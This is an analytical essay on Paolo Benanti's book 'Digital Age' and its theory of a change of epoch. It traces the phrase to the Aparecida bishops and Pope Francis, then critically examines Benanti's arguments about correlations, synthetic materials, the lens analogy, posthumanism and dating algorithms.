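# Paolo Benanti's "Digital Age" and his theory of a change of epoch

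## The book and the phrase "change of epoch"

*Digital Age. Teoria del cambio d'epoca. Persona, famiglia e società* ("Digital Age: a theory of the change of epoch. Person, family and society") is a book by Paolo Benanti, an Italian Franciscan friar and moral theologian who advises the Vatican on artificial intelligence. The Catholic press San Paolo published it in May 2020. Benanti argues that digital technology has opened a new epoch in human history, which he calls the "Digital Age", using the English term even when he writes in Italian.

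The thesis depends on a distinction between an era of change and a change of epoch (in Italian, *cambio d'epoca*). In an era of change, many things change, perhaps very fast, but people keep the same basic terms for understanding themselves and the world. In a change of epoch, those terms change too. Telephones can get cheaper without a change of epoch. But if people come to think of themselves as bundles of information because their machines handle them that way, their basic understanding of themselves has changed, and Benanti believes this is happening. He does not believe that human nature is changing with it. He told the journalist Giordano Cavallari, in an interview about the book for the Italian Catholic site Settimana News, that people's points of reference change in every change of epoch, while "the human being remains" (Cavallari 2020, the main source for Benanti's own account of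 the book).

### The author

Benanti was a bioethicist before he was an authority on AI. Born in Rome in 1973, he belongs to the Third Order Regular of St Francis. He received a doctorate in moral theology from the Pontifical Gregorian University in 2012, with a prize-winning thesis on the cyborg and the human body, according to his speaker profile in the Lucy Institute's *RISE AI Conference*. The profile also quotes his summary of his work: humans have lived in the world for 70,000 years by transforming it, so "the human condition is a techno-human condition". He taught at the Gregorian from 2008 to 2025 and is now an associate professor at LUISS, a private university in Rome, according to *Paolo Benanti*, a profile page from Georgetown University's Berkley Center. He also heads the Italian government's commission on AI and the news media. The Pontifical Gregorian University (2024) dated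 that appointment to 5 January 2024, a little over two months after the United Nations named him to its advisory body on AI. He advised Pope Francis on AI and now advises Leo XIV; *KI-Berater des Papstes*, from the Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress, still described him as the pope's adviser in September 2026. Most of these appointments came after the book. In May 2020 he was a professor of ethics with a growing role at the Vatican, and he wrote for general readers.

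### What the book contains

San Paolo published the Italian edition, a paperback-sized essay of 208 pages, in a series on current affairs and history, according to Libreria Coletti's entry for *Digital Age*. The Madrid publisher Ediciones Encuentro followed with a Spanish edition in 2024, which translated the title as *La Era Digital* and kept the same subtitle.

The clearest outline of the book comes from Marta Medina Balguerías, a theologian at the Comillas Pontifical University in Madrid, who reviewed the Spanish edition for the journal *Razón y Fe*. Her review, *Recensiones* (2024), describes two parts. The first, "Theory of the change of epoch", has only two chapters. In one, Benanti argues that science moved over the last century from a model centred on causes to one centred on correlations (statistical regularities that allow prediction without explanation). In the other, he traces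 the birth of the digital age to "the synthetic", meaning whatever people make by recombining basic components rather than find in nature.

The second part, "Observing the change", has five chapters, on the posthuman (a label for various views that deny a fixed human nature), the new way of being young, sexuality and the family, the myths of mass culture, and the horizons that await the new generation. According to San Paolo's description, Benanti ends each one with the challenges it raises for everyday life. The theory itself therefore takes up two of the book's seven chapters, and the rest is closer to a survey of contemporary life with pastoral and educational questions.

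Every chapter opens with a few lines from a current song. Medina Balguerías considers this original and thinks it is meant to show that pop culture already deals with the book's deeper themes. If an epoch consists in how people understand themselves, the songs they sing are relevant, but a lyric chosen to suit a chapter only illustrates it.

Her most useful remark is that the subtitle describes the book better than the title does. Benanti gives the digital real importance, but in her opinion it is not his only focus and perhaps not even his main one. As she reads him, he conveys that a change of epoch is under way, then looks for the changes at various levels that brought it about. She finds it curious that he spends so long on the synthetic in fields that have nothing digital about them.

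This is hard to reconcile with how the publishers sell the book. San Paolo writes that everything is changing "because of the power of technology", and Encuentro advertises virtual reality, fake news and robotics, none of which has its own chapter in the outline. Benanti told Cavallari that the digital drives human self-understanding more today than ever before. Still, I don't think the reviewer and the author really contradict each other.

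Some of the causes Benanti traces, such as statistics and synthetic materials, lie outside the digital, but the digital remains their most powerful result and gives the epoch its name.

She also notes that Benanti uses few footnotes. He names his sources in the text and lists them in a bibliography. She admires the book's brevity, says that he avoids simplistic verdicts, and raises no objection to the theory. The word "theory" in the subtitle therefore suggests rather more scholarly apparatus than a short essay like this can include.

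Little of the book's text is freely available. San Paolo sells the Italian version in print and as an e-book, and Encuentro sells the translation. Readers without a copy can consult the publishers' descriptions, but must rely on other sources for the rest. Medina Balguerías outlines the chapters, Benanti gives the arguments in interviews and his other writings, and other authors cite single passages. The interviews are good evidence of what Benanti thinks, but weaker evidence of how he argues in the book.

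### The book and the pandemic

The book came out during the first wave of COVID-19, and readers quickly connected the two. By October 2020, one writer had recommended it to charities and civic associations and described the present epoch as "intensified by the pandemic", in an article that the Brazilian Jesuit institute IHU (2020) republished.

Judging by the outline, Benanti does not seem to analyse the pandemic in the book. None of the seven chapters is about it, and San Paolo's description does not mention it, though a mention would surely have helped sales at the time. Benanti did write about the virus that year in two books published by Castelvecchi, both with COVID-19 in the subtitle. One is about plausible scenarios after the pandemic, and the other is about the hopes and fears surrounding the use of technology against the virus.

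Benanti explained how he saw the connection in an interview with the Italian magazine VelvetMag on 16 May 2020. He said the virus "has accelerated processes already existing", such as remote working and other digital processes that had so far stayed out of sight. As background, he said that the Anthropocene, the age of human impact on nature, began with the atomic bomb in 1945 at the latest, and he dated artificial intelligence to the 1960s.

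In the same conversation, Benanti compared what was happening to the ice age that, he said, wiped out the dinosaurs and began a new phase of history. (Most scientists blame an asteroid.) This comparison is at odds with his remark about acceleration, since it implies that the pandemic started something new rather than sped up a change already under way. The remark about acceleration deserves more weight because it fits the book's thesis that digital technology opened the new epoch, whereas the ice age comparison suggests that the virus did. And when Cavallari asked him that December about health care "in times of pandemic", Benanti talked about diagnostic machines and the future of radiologists without discussing the virus.

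### Where the phrase comes from

Benanti did not invent the phrase "change of epoch". Medina Balguerías opened her 2024 review by observing that intellectuals increasingly say we live in a change of epoch more than in an era of changes. Latin America is an important part of the phrase's history in Catholic writing.

In 2007 the bishops of Latin America and the Caribbean held their fifth general conference at Aparecida, in Brazil. The phrase "change of epoch" had already appeared in the preparatory papers, and the bishops kept it in their conclusions. "We are living through a change of epoch whose deepest level is cultural," they wrote in paragraph 44 of the *Documento de Aparecida* (2007) of CELAM, the region's council of bishops. They saw an integral conception of the human being, and of its relation to the world and to God, fading. Their concerns went beyond technology to individualism,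 a life fixed in the present, and the neglect of the common good in favour of immediate desires.

Ten paragraphs earlier, however, the bishops had called science and technology a determining factor in the changes, because they made it possible to manipulate life genetically and created a worldwide communications network that lets people interact in real time across any distance. The bishops also wrote that people need more and more information but understand less and less, and that seeking further information to fill the gaps feeds the anxiety it should relieve. They worried that traditions no longer passed smoothly from one generation to the next, even within the family.

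The theologian Brighenti (2016) recalls that Cardinal Jorge Mario Bergoglio, the future Pope Francis, presided over the commission that drafted this document. VelvetMag quotes a text that Bergoglio wrote before his election, without giving its title or date. The text describes global changes that affect every dimension of the life of "our peoples", and a *cambio epocale*. The wording is so close to the Aparecida paragraphs that Bergoglio may have been restating them, so the quotation is poor evidence of a separate, earlier use.

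A few months after his election, Pope Francis (2013) returned to the subject when speaking to CELAM's leaders in Rio de Janeiro. He said the work at Aparecida had begun with the pastors sharing their concerns in the face of the change of epoch. The Italian text uses *cambio di epoca*, which is nearly Benanti's subtitle. Francis later made the contrast between an era of change and a change of epoch familiar to Italian Catholics in a speech at Florence in November 2015. He repeated it to the Roman Curia, the Vatican's administration, in December 2019, five months before Benanti's book. In January 2025 the Vatican applied the idea directly to machines in *Antiqua et nova*, its doctrinal note on artificial intelligence.

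### What Benanti adds

Much of Benanti's second part covers topics the bishops had already discussed in 2007, including the young, sexuality and the family, and the dream worlds of the mass media. The link with technology was not new either, so Benanti's contribution lies in the order of explanation.

For the bishops, technology was one factor within a larger process, and the usual name for that process was globalisation. Participants in a later-published CELAM seminar said so outright:

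 in CELAM's *Evangelización de la cultura hoy* they start from the premise that economic and cultural globalisation is the main characteristic of the change of epoch. Benanti puts the digital in that place. He also proposes a mechanism, which the bishops had not done. A new instrument changes what people can find out, and what they find out changes how they describe themselves. His model is the convex lens, which gave Europe the telescope and the microscope, and he told Cavallari that the computer is a comparable lever today.

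This makes the claim easier to test. "The deepest level is cultural" is hard to dispute because almost anything could count in its favour. If Benanti is right, there should be particular sciences and habits where the computer has changed the terms in which people describe themselves, and a critic can look for them. But he also has more to prove. The bishops could list technology with the market, the media and the loss of religious tradition without ranking them, while Benanti, in calling this the *Digital* Age, has to show why the digital should come first.

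The tone also differs. The bishops saw some good in the change, including a new regard for the person and for individual conscience, but their account is mostly about loss. Benanti told Cavallari he was neither extremely optimistic nor extremely pessimistic. But he shares the bishops' central religious concern. He wants to keep "the flame of mystery" alight, and he warns against accounts of the human being that leave out transcendence.

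Benanti's theory raises the question of how anyone could recognise a change of epoch while living through it, a difficulty he evidently saw. In a public conversation in Madrid, Luis Prendes, the director general of Fundación Telefónica, reminded him that his book mentions how philosophy sometimes understands reality only by looking back, an idea from Hegel. Prendes asked, in effect, whether talk of a digital era describes what has happened, what is happening or what will happen. In the published extract, *Hay una parte del ser humano que se transfiere a la tecnología* (Benanti and Prendes, 2025), Benanti answers that this is a beautiful moment because people are directing the transformation, and that they must live by the principles of their society. His answer concerns responsibility and doesn't settle the question of timing.

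The question has some force because the labels have already begun to change. In November 2024 San Paolo published another of Benanti's books, *Il crollo di Babele* ("The Collapse of Babel"), on what to do after the end of the dream of the internet. The newspaper *Avvenire* printed an extract, and the introduction to Benanti (2024) describes the book as an account of that dream's fall and the arrival of a new epoch, this time led by artificial intelligence.

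## Why Benanti says the digital opens a new epoch

Benanti's case for a new epoch, spread over the book, interviews and articles, comes down to a short argument:

1. An epoch changes when a new instrument changes how people understand themselves and the cosmos.
2. The convex lens did this, through the telescope and the microscope.
3. The computer is doing it now.
4. So the present is a change of epoch.

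The first premise is Benanti's criterion for a change of epoch, which few inventions meet. In an article on the book for the Italian magazine *Vita*, Dotti (2020) quotes Benanti asking whether the digital is "a simple instrument" or is changing us and the world.

In another book, *Homo Faber*, Benanti explains how an instrument could do that. Aguirre González (2021) quotes the key passage in *Comunicación digital e inteligencia artificial*, a master's thesis on Benanti and two other writers. It says that the mediation of an artefact "co-determines the subjectivity and the objectivity", meaning that a tool shapes both its user and the world as the user experiences it. Benanti gives the example of an assault rifle. Owning one affects how a person sees the world and behaves in society, whatever he does with it.

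In his Madrid conversation with Prendes, Benanti used an example that sounds like the neutral-tool view that *Homo Faber* rejects. He pictured a caveman picking up a stick to open either coconuts or skulls, and said that the ethics of technology has less to do with the technology than with the hand that holds it. His next example, a motorway whose exits determine who gains access and power, returns to the stronger view that tools are not neutral. The epoch argument needs this stronger view, since a neutral tool could change what people do without changing what they think they are.

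A converging lens brings rays from a distant source together at one point, according to *Lens*, a glossary entry from IMSS, the science museum in Florence. Instrument makers used this to enlarge things too far away or too small to see. Benanti told Cavallari that the computer has a similar role today because it indicates where and how to look, and he mentioned neuroscience and the study of the universe.

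Those are good examples. Software uses a good deal of statistics to turn a scanner's magnetic signals into a picture of a working brain, which nobody sees directly. The first image of a black hole, in 2019, came from algorithms that combined data from radio telescopes thousands of kilometres apart. The book's first part adds two broader reasons for grouping the computer with the lens, one about how science gains knowledge and the other about how people make things.

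### From causes to correlations

A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down won't cause one. The needle's fall and the storm are correlated because a drop in air pressure causes both. Knowing the correlation is enough to predict the storm, but saying what would happen if conditions were different requires knowing the cause.

In Madrid, Benanti gave the example of a 20,000-ton ship fitted with sensors. When a sensor picks up an irregular vibration in the engine, an algorithm uses it to predict that the engine will fail in a week, or in ten minutes. The crew can act on that prediction without knowing which part is wearing out. The first chapter of Benanti's book is about this shift toward prediction without knowledge of the cause, across science as a whole. According to the review of the book, he attributes the shift to the development of statistics.

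The digital computer made correlations far easier to find, but it cannot have started the shift towards them, because Francis Galton and Karl Pearson worked out the mathematics of correlation in the 1880s and 1890s. Statistics also gave science one of its best tools for finding causes, the randomised experiment, which Ronald Fisher developed in the 1920s. If researchers give a drug to a randomly chosen half of their patients, a large difference between the two halves afterwards is evidence that the drug caused it.

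Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, made the boldest version of the correlation claim in "The End of Theory", published on 23 June 2008. Pistone (2017) records that he began with the statistician George Box's line "All models are wrong, but some are useful". Anderson was inspired by Google, which could rank web pages without a theory of why one page was better than another. According to Lampo, Mancarella and Piga (2018), he concluded that, given enough data, scientists can extract predictions directly, so building models and trying to falsify them becomes obsolete. Machine learning provides the technical means. Corazza writes in *Big Data L’annuncio della «fine della teoria»* that the idea caused most excitement in business but also won over some data scientists. *Big Data* (2018), one of the replies, asks in terms close to Benanti's whether "a new epoch" has begun in which data make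 Galileo's method obsolete.

Benanti agrees with some of this diagnosis but shares little of the enthusiasm. He told VelvetMag that people now rely on machines as the ancients relied on oracles, which gave answers without reasons.

Anderson's version fails because some unrelated quantities will look correlated by chance, and collecting more kinds of data produces more of these false correlations. Suppose a researcher records 1,000 unrelated quantities, which form 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs. At the usual 5% level of statistical significance, each pair has a one in twenty chance of looking correlated, so about 25,000 pairs will. With 10,000 unrelated quantities, there are nearly 50 million pairs and about 2.5 million false correlations.

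Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo gave a more general reply in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (2016), using Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics about patterns that no large enough collection can avoid. For example, however the numbers from 1 to 9 are coloured red or blue, three equally spaced numbers will share a colour. Nine numbers are enough to guarantee this pattern without any underlying cause. Calude and Longo prove that very large databases must likewise contain correlations due only to the databases' size, whatever the data are about, and that most correlations are spurious in this sense.

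Correlations can still be useful, because researchers can test them on fresh data. Of the 25,000 chance correlations, about 1,250 would pass a second test at the same level, about 62 would pass a third, and about three would pass a fourth, while a real regularity would usually keep passing. But the barometer correlation would pass every time too, so fresh data can show that a correlation is dependable without showing what causes what.

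The philosopher Byung-Chul Han, whom Aguirre González compares with Benanti, objects instead that correlation is a rudimentary form of knowledge. He also thinks big data cannot detect the improbable, singular events that decide history.

### A hurricane model and a proof

Two results from 2026 pull Benanti's claim about science in opposite directions.

Google DeepMind's hurricane model is the sort of case Benanti needs. AFP (2026), in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, reported that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. Conventional forecasting programs calculate tomorrow's weather from equations for moving air and heat, whereas DeepMind's model learned patterns from data. When the company introduced the model in June 2025, it said the training data came from a reconstruction of past weather over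 the whole Earth and a database of nearly 5,000 cyclones observed over the previous 45 years.

That is very different from simple pattern-matching. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz tried something like pattern-matching in 1969, when he searched five years of northern-hemisphere weather records for pairs of days so alike that what followed one would forecast what followed the other. He found no really good matches. DeepMind's model forecasts from learned patterns, but it succeeds partly because physicists' knowledge of causes helped produce the data it learned from. Those data are reconstructions of past weather, which meteorologists build by combining observations with a physical model of the atmosphere that fills in the places and hours nobody measured. This fits the conclusion of *Data science and the art of modelling* (2020), a paper critical of Anderson, that data science works best in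 combination with modelling.

The other result is a proof. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, as Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. A computer program has confirmed that each step follows by fixed rules from what came before. Unlike even a strong correlation, the theorem allows no exceptions.

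The agents run on language models, which learned from statistical patterns in text, yet they can produce strict deductions. So digital science is not simply moving from causes to correlations, which counts against the first chapter of Benanti's theory as the review describes it. But the same ability may help the lens analogy, because a machine that finds proofs people could not find is more fully an instrument of discovery than one that only spots regularities. Benanti could add that checking a proof establishes that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why.

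### The synthetic

Benanti's other support is the spread of "the synthetic", or recombined components, which is clearest in chemistry. In 1856 William Perkin, a chemistry student, accidentally made a purple dye while trying to make the malaria drug quinine from substances in coal tar. Chemists later made drugs, fibres, rubber and plastics from simpler substances. In biology, Carrà's *Il secolo della biologia sintetica* traces the term "synthetic biology" to the early twentieth century and describes the synthetic operation as combining different parts into a unified whole.

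In a blog post that closes a series on the subject, Benanti (2021) says synthetic reality appeared by chance and then attracted Western industry. He says it grew out of a combination of industrial chemistry, late nineteenth-century capitalism, the military interests of twentieth-century states, and mass culture. It began as a way of making substances and became a category that raises philosophical and ethical questions everywhere, above all whether people may do whatever they now can. Parts of the post closely match what Dotti reported from Benanti in October 2020, so the post is probably close to the book.

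One plausible link between the purple dye and the computer is that digital machines do to information what chemists did to matter. They break a song, a photograph or a letter down into the same two symbols, which they can recombine into a song nobody sang or a photograph of a place that does not exist. On this reading, synthetic chemistry prepared people to see the world as a stock of components, and the computer extended that habit to everything people can record.

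This gives the theory some historical depth but makes the name "Digital Age" harder to defend. Synthetic dyes are almost a century older than electronic computers, and if the synthetic made the digital possible, it seems more basic. Benanti also ends the 2021 post by imagining the birth of "a synthetic universe".

### Why the lens?

Benanti dates the convex lens, the telescope and the microscope to the fifteenth century in both the Cavallari interview and Dotti's article. But Italians were already wearing spectacles with convex lenses by the end of the thirteenth century, and the telescope and the compound microscope were not invented until around 1600.

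The slip matters because printing is a strong rival. In *Il dato è tratto*, the physicist Rasetti (2019) compares the big data revolution to Gutenberg's movable type, and expects bits to do far more than type did to spread knowledge and shift power. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that printing helped to make modern astronomy possible, because it let astronomers in different cities compare identical texts and tables. Electricity is another rival. Luigi Galvani made the legs of dead frogs twitch in the 1780s, starting a line of research that led people to think of their own nerves as electrical.

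The argument for the lens is that it can reveal what nobody has seen, whereas a press spreads what somebody already knows and a power station mostly drives other machines. In 1610 Galileo reported that he had seen moons circling Jupiter through his telescope, which showed that not everything in the sky goes round the Earth. If only an instrument of discovery can open an epoch, the computer qualifies, and it also spreads existing knowledge, as the press does.

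But Benanti has also given a list of precedents that includes no instruments. In *Guardare il cambiamento* (2020), an article he wrote for the Vatican newspaper L'Osservatore Romano a month after the book came out, he names three scientific revolutions that changed how humans see themselves. Copernicus removed humanity from the centre of the universe, Darwin removed it from the centre of the animal kingdom, and Freud showed that the mind is partly hidden from itself. Computing is the fourth revolution in this scheme, which comes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Floridi also coined "onlife" for a life lived in permanent connection, a word the magazine Sette (2020) had explained to its readers that March.

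Copernicus published his theory in 1543, more than sixty years before anyone pointed a telescope at the sky, and neither Darwin nor Freud owed his main idea to a new device. Benanti recognizes the difference, writing that the fourth revolution is wholly technological and comes from computing technologies rather than theories of computing. His first premise therefore needs to be loosened to say that a change in self-understanding opens an epoch, whether or not an instrument causes that change. The looser premise is more believable, but if it means that Darwin and Freud each opened an epoch, the digital age is the latest of several and looks less exceptional.

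It may also be too early to say what the electronic computer has done to human self-understanding. The computer is around eighty years old. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw bacteria through a microscope in the 1670s, but physicians did not generally accept that germs cause disease until about two hundred years later.

### What is different after 70,000 years of technology?

Benanti's best-known thesis, that humans have lived in a techno-human condition for 70,000 years, is hard to reconcile with his theory of epochs. If technology has always shaped humans, one more technology should not be enough to begin a new epoch.

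The two claims are compatible, because humans can always have lived by means of technology and still have greatly changed how they do so a few times. Benanti still has to say what sets this change apart. He came closest in Madrid, where he told Prendes that the machine of the Industrial Revolution was a substitute for human force. When people began using information to control machines, he said, they "changed the machine for ever". Any difference in the world, whether a vibration in an engine or a viewer's choice of film, can now become information for a machine to act on.

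This is a difference in kind and not just in speed, because an engine takes over some of the work of muscles, while a computer takes over some of the work of noticing and deciding. But information was controlling machines long before the computer. From 1788 James Watt's steam engines had a governor that sensed the engine's speed and adjusted the steam, and from about 1804 Joseph-Marie Jacquard's looms wove patterns from punched cards. Barbieri writes in *La digitalizzazione, strategia per addomesticare l’informazione* that digital transformation characterises the present but has distant origins.

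Benanti could answer that a governor handles one kind of information and a loom another, while a computer can handle any kind that people can encode. That generality is new and is probably the best candidate for the break he needs. It explains how the same machine could come into use in neuroscience, astronomy and the home within a few decades. But it does not by itself show that people understand themselves differently as a result.

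### When did it begin?

Benanti's dates vary. He told VelvetMag that he dates the Anthropocene to 1945 and the atomic bomb, and AI to the 1960s. In *L'Osservatore Romano* he dates the influence of computing on human self-understanding to the 1950s. In the 2021 blog post he places the new world in the future and says it depends on how the generation born since 2000 answers certain questions over the next twenty years. He also uses the word "epoch" loosely. In the Cavallari interview he says that each epoch has had its own challenge, but he then lists the challenges by decade, from the war in the 1940s to hedonism in the 1990s, which by his own distinction are changes within an era.

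Martin Hilbert and Priscila López offer a firmer date in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011). They estimated the capacity of 60 analogue and digital technologies, from paper and videotape to hard disks, for the years 1986 to 2007. Digital storage overtook analogue in 2002 and made up 94% of total storage capacity by 2007. But the date depends on the measure, because digital technologies had dominated telecommunications since 1990.

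Benanti's criterion for a new epoch is a change in how people understand themselves, and neither 1945 nor 2002 measures that. The bomb changed what humans can do to the planet, so 1945 is a better date for the Anthropocene than for the digital age. The 2002 date comes from Hilbert and López's figures on where people keep their information. To fix a date on Benanti's terms, a historian would have to find out when ordinary people began to describe themselves in the language of computing, and the answer would probably be a span of decades.

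### Is the "digital revolution" an ideology?

The media historian Gabriele Balbi sees the vagueness about dates as part of the story people tell about the digital revolution. In *The Digital Revolution*, Balbi (2023) studies the belief that digitisation is a radical break with the past, and calls that belief an ideology. He means first that it is a complete view of the world, which seems to explain every field of life and which billions of people take for granted. An ideology can also be a distorted way of thinking, and Balbi thinks this sense partly applies too, since companies profit from the idea. But he thinks the revolution's promoters mostly believe in it themselves, and he speaks of self-conviction or self-deception.

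*La rivoluzione digitale* (Balbi, 2023), a set of slides for a talk in Turin, lists proposed start dates for the digital revolution, from 1800 to the 1990s, along with suggestions that it is already over or has yet to begin properly. Balbi calls this uncertainty a strategy. He also says that the revolution's promoters keep describing it as disruptive, total, irresistible, still to come and permanent. They make grand comparisons too. In 1983 the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos said that the computer would probably affect people more than the Industrial Revolution had. Ten years later Louis Rossetto of *Wired* could think of no parallel except perhaps the discovery of fire.

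Much of Balbi's list fits Benanti uncomfortably well. He gives several start dates and makes a grand comparison of his own. He says the digital touches every aspect of existence, and he places the decisive questions in the next twenty years. Ediciones Encuentro promotes the book by calling the Digital Age "the new era" of human history. Benanti was not alone in announcing a new era. In April 2020, a month before *Digital Age* appeared, Ferrera (2020) wrote in *Corriere della Sera* about another Italian book on the threshold of a new digital civilisation. Benanti rejects one item on Balbi's list, "irresistible", because he insists that people are directing the change and must answer for it.

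Benanti could accept most of Balbi's account and still keep his thesis. Balbi writes that the idea of a digital revolution guides behaviour and transforms societies. If billions of people now believe they are living through such a revolution, and act accordingly, their understanding of themselves has changed. By Benanti's criterion, that change would mark a new epoch even if much of the sales talk about the revolution were false.

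This reply defends the claim that something has changed, but doesn't show that the computer caused the change. Decades of advertising and magazine covers might have had the same effect. Benanti still needs an example in which the computer, like Galileo's telescope, led to new findings that changed how people understand themselves. Neuroscience, which he mentioned to Cavallari, is probably the best place to look for one.

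## What the digital age does to the idea of the human being

In Benanti's view, only the way people describe themselves has changed, not what they are. His main example comes from genetics. He told Cavallari that people once defined themselves as "embodied spirits" and later through the mind and its ability to reason. Now they tend to describe themselves as information, above all the information in their DNA.

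He had linked this to the computer a year earlier, in an interview with La Stampa (2019). He called the computer's new instrument a "macroscope", which shows reality as correlations in data. He added that since the discovery of DNA, scientists have studied life through the information coded in its chemical bases.

The history only partly supports him. James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953 with X-ray images and metal models, and they wrote that year of the "genetical information" it carries. Biologists therefore had the vocabulary of information before computers did much for biology. But assembling the three billion letters of a human genome required computers, as did the services that let people post a saliva sample and get back a report on their ancestry and health.

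Benanti accepts the science but objects to an inference that some people draw from it. They reason that if the information in a body can exist outside that body, then only the information is important about a person, not the physical matter. From this they conclude that people may remake their humanity as they please by rewriting the information.

Neither conclusion follows, and the reasons don't depend on theology. A musical score can survive a fire in the concert hall, but there is no music until somebody plays it. Identical twins start life with the same DNA but are two people. Editing genes also doesn't commit anyone to the idea that a person is a sequence of letters. Regulators approved the first gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease in 2023, and a patient can accept it simply to stop the pain. So Benanti is really objecting to the belief that nothing about a human being is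 off limits.

Benanti also uses an everyday comparison to explain how a human being differs from a server if life is based on information. Media2000's *La crisi epistemologica di Paolo Benanti* quotes his suggestion to compare a duck with a hairdryer, which has a similar shape. Anyone who switches off the hairdryer can switch it on again, but anyone who kills the duck can only eat it. This distinguishes living things from appliances, but it doesn't distinguish humans from other animals. Someone who thinks life is information could also answer that the duck stays dead only because nobody knows how to restore the information it lost.

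Benanti's article in L'Osservatore Romano makes his position less clear. He wrote there that people now see themselves as "inforgs", or interconnected informational organisms, and that the computing revolution is bringing to light the "intrinsically informational nature" of human agents. This wording implies that the revolution has revealed something true about humans. Copernicus changed how people described the Earth's place, but he was also right that it moves. If the comparison holds, people who describe themselves as information are at least partly right. Benanti can consistently say that humans are informational without being *only* information, but he then needs to explain which part of the new self-description is a discovery and which is a mistake.

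### A "new man"?

In its blurb for Benanti's book, San Paolo asks who the "new man" of the Digital Age is. Ediciones Encuentro asks the same about the "new human being" and adds that technology is transforming "ourselves". This seems to be the opposite of what Benanti told Cavallari.

The two are compatible if "new" refers to how people live and what they take themselves to be. Benanti gave an example in his conversation with Prendes, though he was making a different point. He said that people used to tell someone in mental distress "you're not normal" or "you're a monster", but can now call some kinds of suffering a mental illness. The suffering may be the same as before, but a person with a diagnosis can look for treatment and meet others with the same diagnosis. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a looping effect, in which people change in response to how others classify them. A new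 self-description can therefore change people a good deal without changing human nature.

The phrase also has an older Christian sense of moral renewal, as when the Letter to the Ephesians tells believers to "put on the new man". Even so, it is an awkward slogan for an author who says that the human being remains.

### Braidotti and the posthuman

Benanti says that transhuman and posthuman writers have given up on a fixed human nature and so think people can be whatever they want. He grants that these writers do not form a single school. Some fit his description well. In 1999, for example, the transhumanist philosopher Max More published an open letter to Mother Nature announcing that humans would take charge of their own genetic programming.

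The philosopher Rosi Braidotti (2015) begins *Lo posthumano*, the Spanish edition of her 2013 English book, by observing that not everyone can say with confidence that they have always been human. She argues that since the Enlightenment, "human" has meant a rational subject who is also a citizen, a property owner and a holder of rights. For much of that time, this description excluded most women and everyone in slavery. She also thinks that living matter organises itself and that nature and culture can't be cleanly separated. In her view, people who appeal to a fixed human nature mistake one particular kind of person for everybody.

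But she does not conclude that people may redesign themselves at will. She attacks the trade in genetic material for turning the code of life into capital, and calls the result a perverse form of the posthuman. She also distinguishes her criticism of humanism from contempt for people. Her example of such contempt is a Finnish student who killed eight people at his school in 2007, after posting a video of himself in a T-shirt that read "Humanity is overrated". Her stated ideals include respect for human dignity, and she readily admits that they are compatible with humanist values.

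Braidotti complains that conservative and religious forces are trying to put the human back inside natural law. Her complaint fits Benanti less well than it might seem to, because his techno-human thesis also denies that humans ever lived apart from their tools. In Madrid he moved closer still to her view, telling Prendes that being human "is not something that is defined" but a "living question" with a history. That is hard to reconcile with his complaint that posthuman thinkers have given up looking for a defined human nature.

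Benanti does not treat human dignity as an open question. When Cavallari asked whether a limit that cannot be crossed defines the human being, Benanti preferred to speak of a foundation, the recognition of a common humanity. Whenever people have ignored this foundation, he said, they have slid into brutality.

An atheist can accept all of that. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights appeals to human dignity without mentioning God. Benanti also uses secular terms in a 2025 book on whether man is an algorithm. According to the Pirelli Foundation's *The dignity of man in the face of machines*, he describes dignity there as a threshold below which human coexistence must not fall.

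Benanti draws on faith to explain why every person has this dignity. He says that people are creatures before a Creator, that faith recognises each person's uniqueness as God's work, and that humans have a destiny beyond this life. Readers who reject this need another explanation. Kant's was that rational beings can set their own ends, but this is hard to apply to newborn babies and people with severe dementia, whom Benanti's explanation easily covers.

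Braidotti's point about exclusion still applies to the secular part of the reply. The American founders declared that all men are created equal, but many of them owned slaves. Benanti can answer that they applied a sound principle too narrowly, and that anyone who criticises them for it relies on the same principle. That answer seems right for people, but it doesn't cover the farm animals whose treatment Braidotti condemns in her introduction.

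### Love and the dating algorithm

Cavallari noted that the book gives special attention to affection in the digital age. Benanti explained that this is because people can now type in a description of their ideal partner. He said they are tempted to trust an algorithm instead of "that strange thing called love", because the algorithm seems to remove the doubt involved in believing another person. He fears that statistical probability will replace the gift of oneself and produce narcissists who see a partner as an object with a function.

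An algorithm can choose who meets whom, but it cannot remove that doubt, because it cannot guarantee that the other person will still be faithful in ten years. Benanti seems to agree, since he says only that people *think* it resolves the doubt, and he fears what this belief does to them.

Surveys of couples give the fear weak support. *Meeting partners online is related to lower relationship satisfaction and love* (2025) surveyed 6,646 people with partners in 50 countries, of whom 16% had met their partner online. Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues compared the people whose relationships had begun in 2010 or later, adjusting for age, gender, social status and length of relationship. Those who had met offline rated their satisfaction at 4.28 out of 5 on average, against 4.20 for those who had met online. On commitment, the measure closest to Benanti's gift of oneself, the scores were 4.31 and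 4.23.

The difference is in the direction Benanti would expect, but eight hundredths of a point between two mostly contented groups is far too small to show a generation of narcissists. The survey also cannot show that meeting online caused the difference, since people who look for partners online may differ from others in personality or self-esteem. Respondents could say only whether they had met their partner "online" or "in a traditional way", so two people who met in a chess forum count as online, although no software matched them.

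An older survey of 19,131 Americans who had married between 2005 and 2012, by John Cacioppo and colleagues, found the opposite. Those who had met online were slightly more satisfied and less likely to have separated. The dating company eHarmony paid for the research. Kowal and colleagues suggest that dating has changed since then, from websites with detailed profiles and matching algorithms to apps that encourage quick decisions based on looks. If they are right, Benanti should worry more about swiping than about algorithmic matching, though the apps also use algorithms to decide which profiles people see.

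*Romeo swipes Juliet left!?* (2026) comes closer to describing the attitude Benanti fears. People with more problematic, addiction-like use of dating apps found love less meaningful and took a more pragmatic view of it. But people who already see love that way may be more drawn to the apps, and most users are not compulsive.

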